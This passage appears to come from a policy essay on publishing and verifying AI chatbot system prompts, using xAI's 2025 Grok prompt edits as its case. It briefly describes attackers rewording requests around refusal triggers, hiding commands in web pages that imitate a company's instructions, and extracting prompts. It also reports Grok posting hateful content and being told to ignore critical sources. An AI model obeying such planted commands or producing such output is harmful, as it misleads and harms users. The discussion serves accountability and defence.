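A record of changes shows when an instruction was added and what it replaced. Researchers can then check whether answers changed at the same time, and rerun the old versions. Neumann and colleagues excerpt Grok's log for July 2025, which shows why this is useful. According to the log, xAI deleted the line about "politically incorrect" claims on 9 July, and on 12 July added a new version that allowed politically incorrect responses if they were well substantiated. Press accounts dated the restoration to 15 July. The log's earlier date may help explain why the *New York Times* found Grok's answers moving right again with the prompt it dated 11 July.

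Even this log leaves the exact times unclear. Reporters saw the July deletion on the evening of the 8th in the United States, so the log's date is probably in another time zone. Entries should include the hour and time zone so that readers can tell whether an edit came before or after an incident when the two were only hours apart.

The entries should also explain each change. Neumann and colleagues want companies to record its purpose, its expected effects and a plan for undoing it. Without these details, outsiders can easily confuse one event with another, as the researchers do when they attribute Grok's July 2025 posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the "white genocide" replies in May.

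### Proof that the published text is the one running

A perfect archive is of little use if the chatbot is following something else. Besides making the automatic updates that Willison recommended to xAI, a company could prove that the two texts match:

1. It publishes the prompt together with a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash.
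2. Its servers calculate the hash again from the company's instructions as they reach the model, after all other software has finished adding to them.
3. An outside party compares the two continuously and raises an alarm if they differ.

The servers would have to leave anything that varies between users, such as their messages and stored memories, out of the hash. A dishonest company could report the published hash while running another prompt, so the outside party needs enough access to the servers to check that the hash was calculated from the prompt in use. A match shows only that the text is the same, not how the model was trained or which websites the search tool blocks.

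Letting the model repeat its prompt to anyone who asks is a much simpler way to check the published version, though not a conclusive one. A company that publishes its prompt but tells the model to keep it secret gives up an easy way to earn trust.

### Notices to users

A notice in the chat window would reach people who never look at a file on GitHub. After xAI's edit of 6 July 2025, for example, it could have read: "Grok now treats opinions in the media as biased. Read the full instructions." Companies could show it once to every user and keep it available in the settings.

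The company would have to decide which changes are political, which is difficult. In tests that followed the *Washington Post*'s method, a 30-word limit on answers was associated with a large rise in purely left-leaning ones, and nobody writing such a limit would have thought to announce it. If the company announced every edit, users would soon ignore the notices, especially at the rate xAI was editing Grok's prompt that July. A workable rule might require a notice when an edit mentions a political subject, a public figure or the trustworthiness of sources, or when political answers shift in testing.

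When a company announces a prompt change, quoting the changed line is safer than describing it. xAI could have announced, "We have improved Grok's accuracy on current events," and might have believed it, without showing users what had changed.

### Who approved a change

An approval record would help outsiders distinguish an employee's mistake from company policy. xAI blamed an individual for a line protecting Musk and Trump that appeared in February 2025, and did so again after the "white genocide" replies in May. Nobody outside the company could check either claim. A record of who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it went live would have supported or contradicted xAI's account.

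Publishing the names of employees who propose and approve prompt edits could expose junior staff to harassment, particularly over a subject like South Africa. Job titles would usually be enough for the public, and companies could keep the names for auditors. The record would also omit pressure from outside the approval system. If an owner publicly complains about a chatbot's politics and an engineer then proposes an edit, the record will show the engineer's proposal and a manager's signature, but not the owner's complaint.

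### Testing before and after

Tests can measure how much a prompt change affects the model's answers, which can't be determined from the prompt's text alone. The company would give an outside group the old prompt and the proposed one, and the group would ask the model the same political questions many times under each. After release, the group would repeat the questions in the live product, because the search tool or other additions may alter the answers.

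Small shifts take a lot of answers to detect. Suppose that the share of answers leaning left is *p*₁ under the old prompt and *p*₂ under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of answers needed under each prompt is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 380 answers for each prompt, and detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so asking one question 1,560 times would not be enough. The test would still cost little for a company that serves millions of people.

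A test can detect only problems that its questions cover. A survey about taxes, abortion and immigration would have missed the February 2025 instruction about Musk, Trump and misinformation. Testers who can read the new prompt know what to ask about, which is a good reason to require both the text and the test. For an urgent repair, such as removing a line that is producing hate speech, the company should be able to make the edit at once and publish the test results a few days later.

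### Objections to full publication

Companies that keep their prompts secret worry that attackers will use them, but they could withhold the security passages and publish the rest. Attackers who know which phrases trigger a refusal can try to reword their requests, and others can hide commands in web pages, written to imitate the company's own instructions. These risks are real, but they concern safeguards against things like malware more than lines about newspapers or political balance. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since attackers can often extract the prompt anyway, while law-abiding users don't see it.

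The trade-secret argument is stronger for the prompt of an elaborate coding tool than for a sentence about contested topics. Anthropic has published its main chatbot prompts since 2024, and this has hardly hurt its revenue. The survey participants had little sympathy for commercial objections and worried least about legal liability and brand damage.

Disclosure is harder when business customers write their own prompts. A bank may put its fraud rules in the prompt of a customer-service chatbot, and the developer of the underlying model has no right to publish them. Each organisation should therefore disclose only the political instructions it adds. Anthropic or xAI would publish its own, and so would a media company that runs a chatbot for the public. A bank whose chatbot discusses only overdrafts would have none to report. When several firms are involved, it is difficult to trace who contributed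 what, and Neumann and colleagues recommend keeping a record of where each instruction came from.

The hardest objection to answer is that a clean prompt can reassure people even when a company has steered the model through training. Lasser notes that steering by training is much more opaque than steering by prompt. In the farming experiment, KIberblick reports, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned lean, so little of what shapes an agent's choices may be visible in its prompt. People who follow an agent's assigned lean would presumably also follow its trained preferences, which would not appear in any published prompt.

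A disclosure rule might encourage companies to move political instructions from prompts into training. They would then lose most of the advantages of steering through a prompt, because they could no longer respond to an owner's complaint overnight or drop a change within minutes if it went wrong. Outside tests of the whole product would still detect a slant, whether it came from prompts or training. Publishing prompts is worthwhile even if slower methods of steering remain, because it would make the quickest one visible.

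Another risk is that opponents will quote a reasonable line out of context. An instruction to make the best case for a position could look like propaganda if someone left out the requirement to include opposing arguments. Publishing the reasons for a line would help fair-minded readers understand it, but it wouldn't stop others from quoting it misleadingly.

### Less than full publication

A company that won't publish its whole prompt could publish only the lines about politics. This would keep its security rules private and spare readers thousands of words about file formats. But the company would choose which lines to publish, and some lines affect political answers without mentioning politics. xAI, for example, might well have left out the old instruction that told Grok to match the tone of a post.

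Companies could also let independent auditors privately read the full prompt, including any text that software adds, and run tests without revealing trade secrets. The public would have to trust the auditors, so they should be free to publish their conclusions without the company's permission, and the company shouldn't be able to fire them over a critical report. Annual audits would miss most changes to a prompt that a company can edit several times in a week.

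The two options work better together. The company would publish the lines of its prompt that concern politics, and auditors with continuous access to the full prompt would confirm that nothing important was left out. A third option is to publish the whole prompt after a delay of, say, 30 days. That would serve historians and researchers well, but if the company changed the prompt a week before an election, voters wouldn't see the change until after the vote.

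### What would have exposed the July 2025 instructions

xAI accidentally restored old instructions to Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and made them public four days later. Those instructions are a good test of these disclosures.

| Disclosure | What it would have shown | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt file | Nothing, because other code added the instructions | Not before xAI released them |
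| Dated record of edits to that file | No edit that night | Not at all |
| Continuous hash comparison | A mismatch between the published text and the live one | Within minutes of 11 p.m. |
| Notice to users | Nothing, unless the mismatch triggered it automatically | Within minutes, if automatic |
| Approval record | Approval of a code update, but not of the old instructions | During the investigation |
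| Daily outside test | Offensive replies, if it included hostile threads | At the next run, perhaps early on 8 July |

The hash comparison would have been the quickest, but xAI would have learned from the alarm only that something was wrong. Staff would then have had to read the complete text. If they had read it promptly, they could have removed the instructions overnight, before most of the hateful posts.

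If the same faulty code had instead added the February line about ignoring sources that criticised Musk and Trump, users might have taken days to notice, because Grok would have posted nothing as shocking as praise for Hitler. A daily test without a question about misinformation would have missed the change, but the hash comparison would still have detected it within minutes.

Comparing hashes would not have exposed the line if xAI had approved it and added it to the published prompt, because the hashes would have matched. Readers could still have found the line in the public file and its log, as reporters did with the "politically incorrect" line that July.
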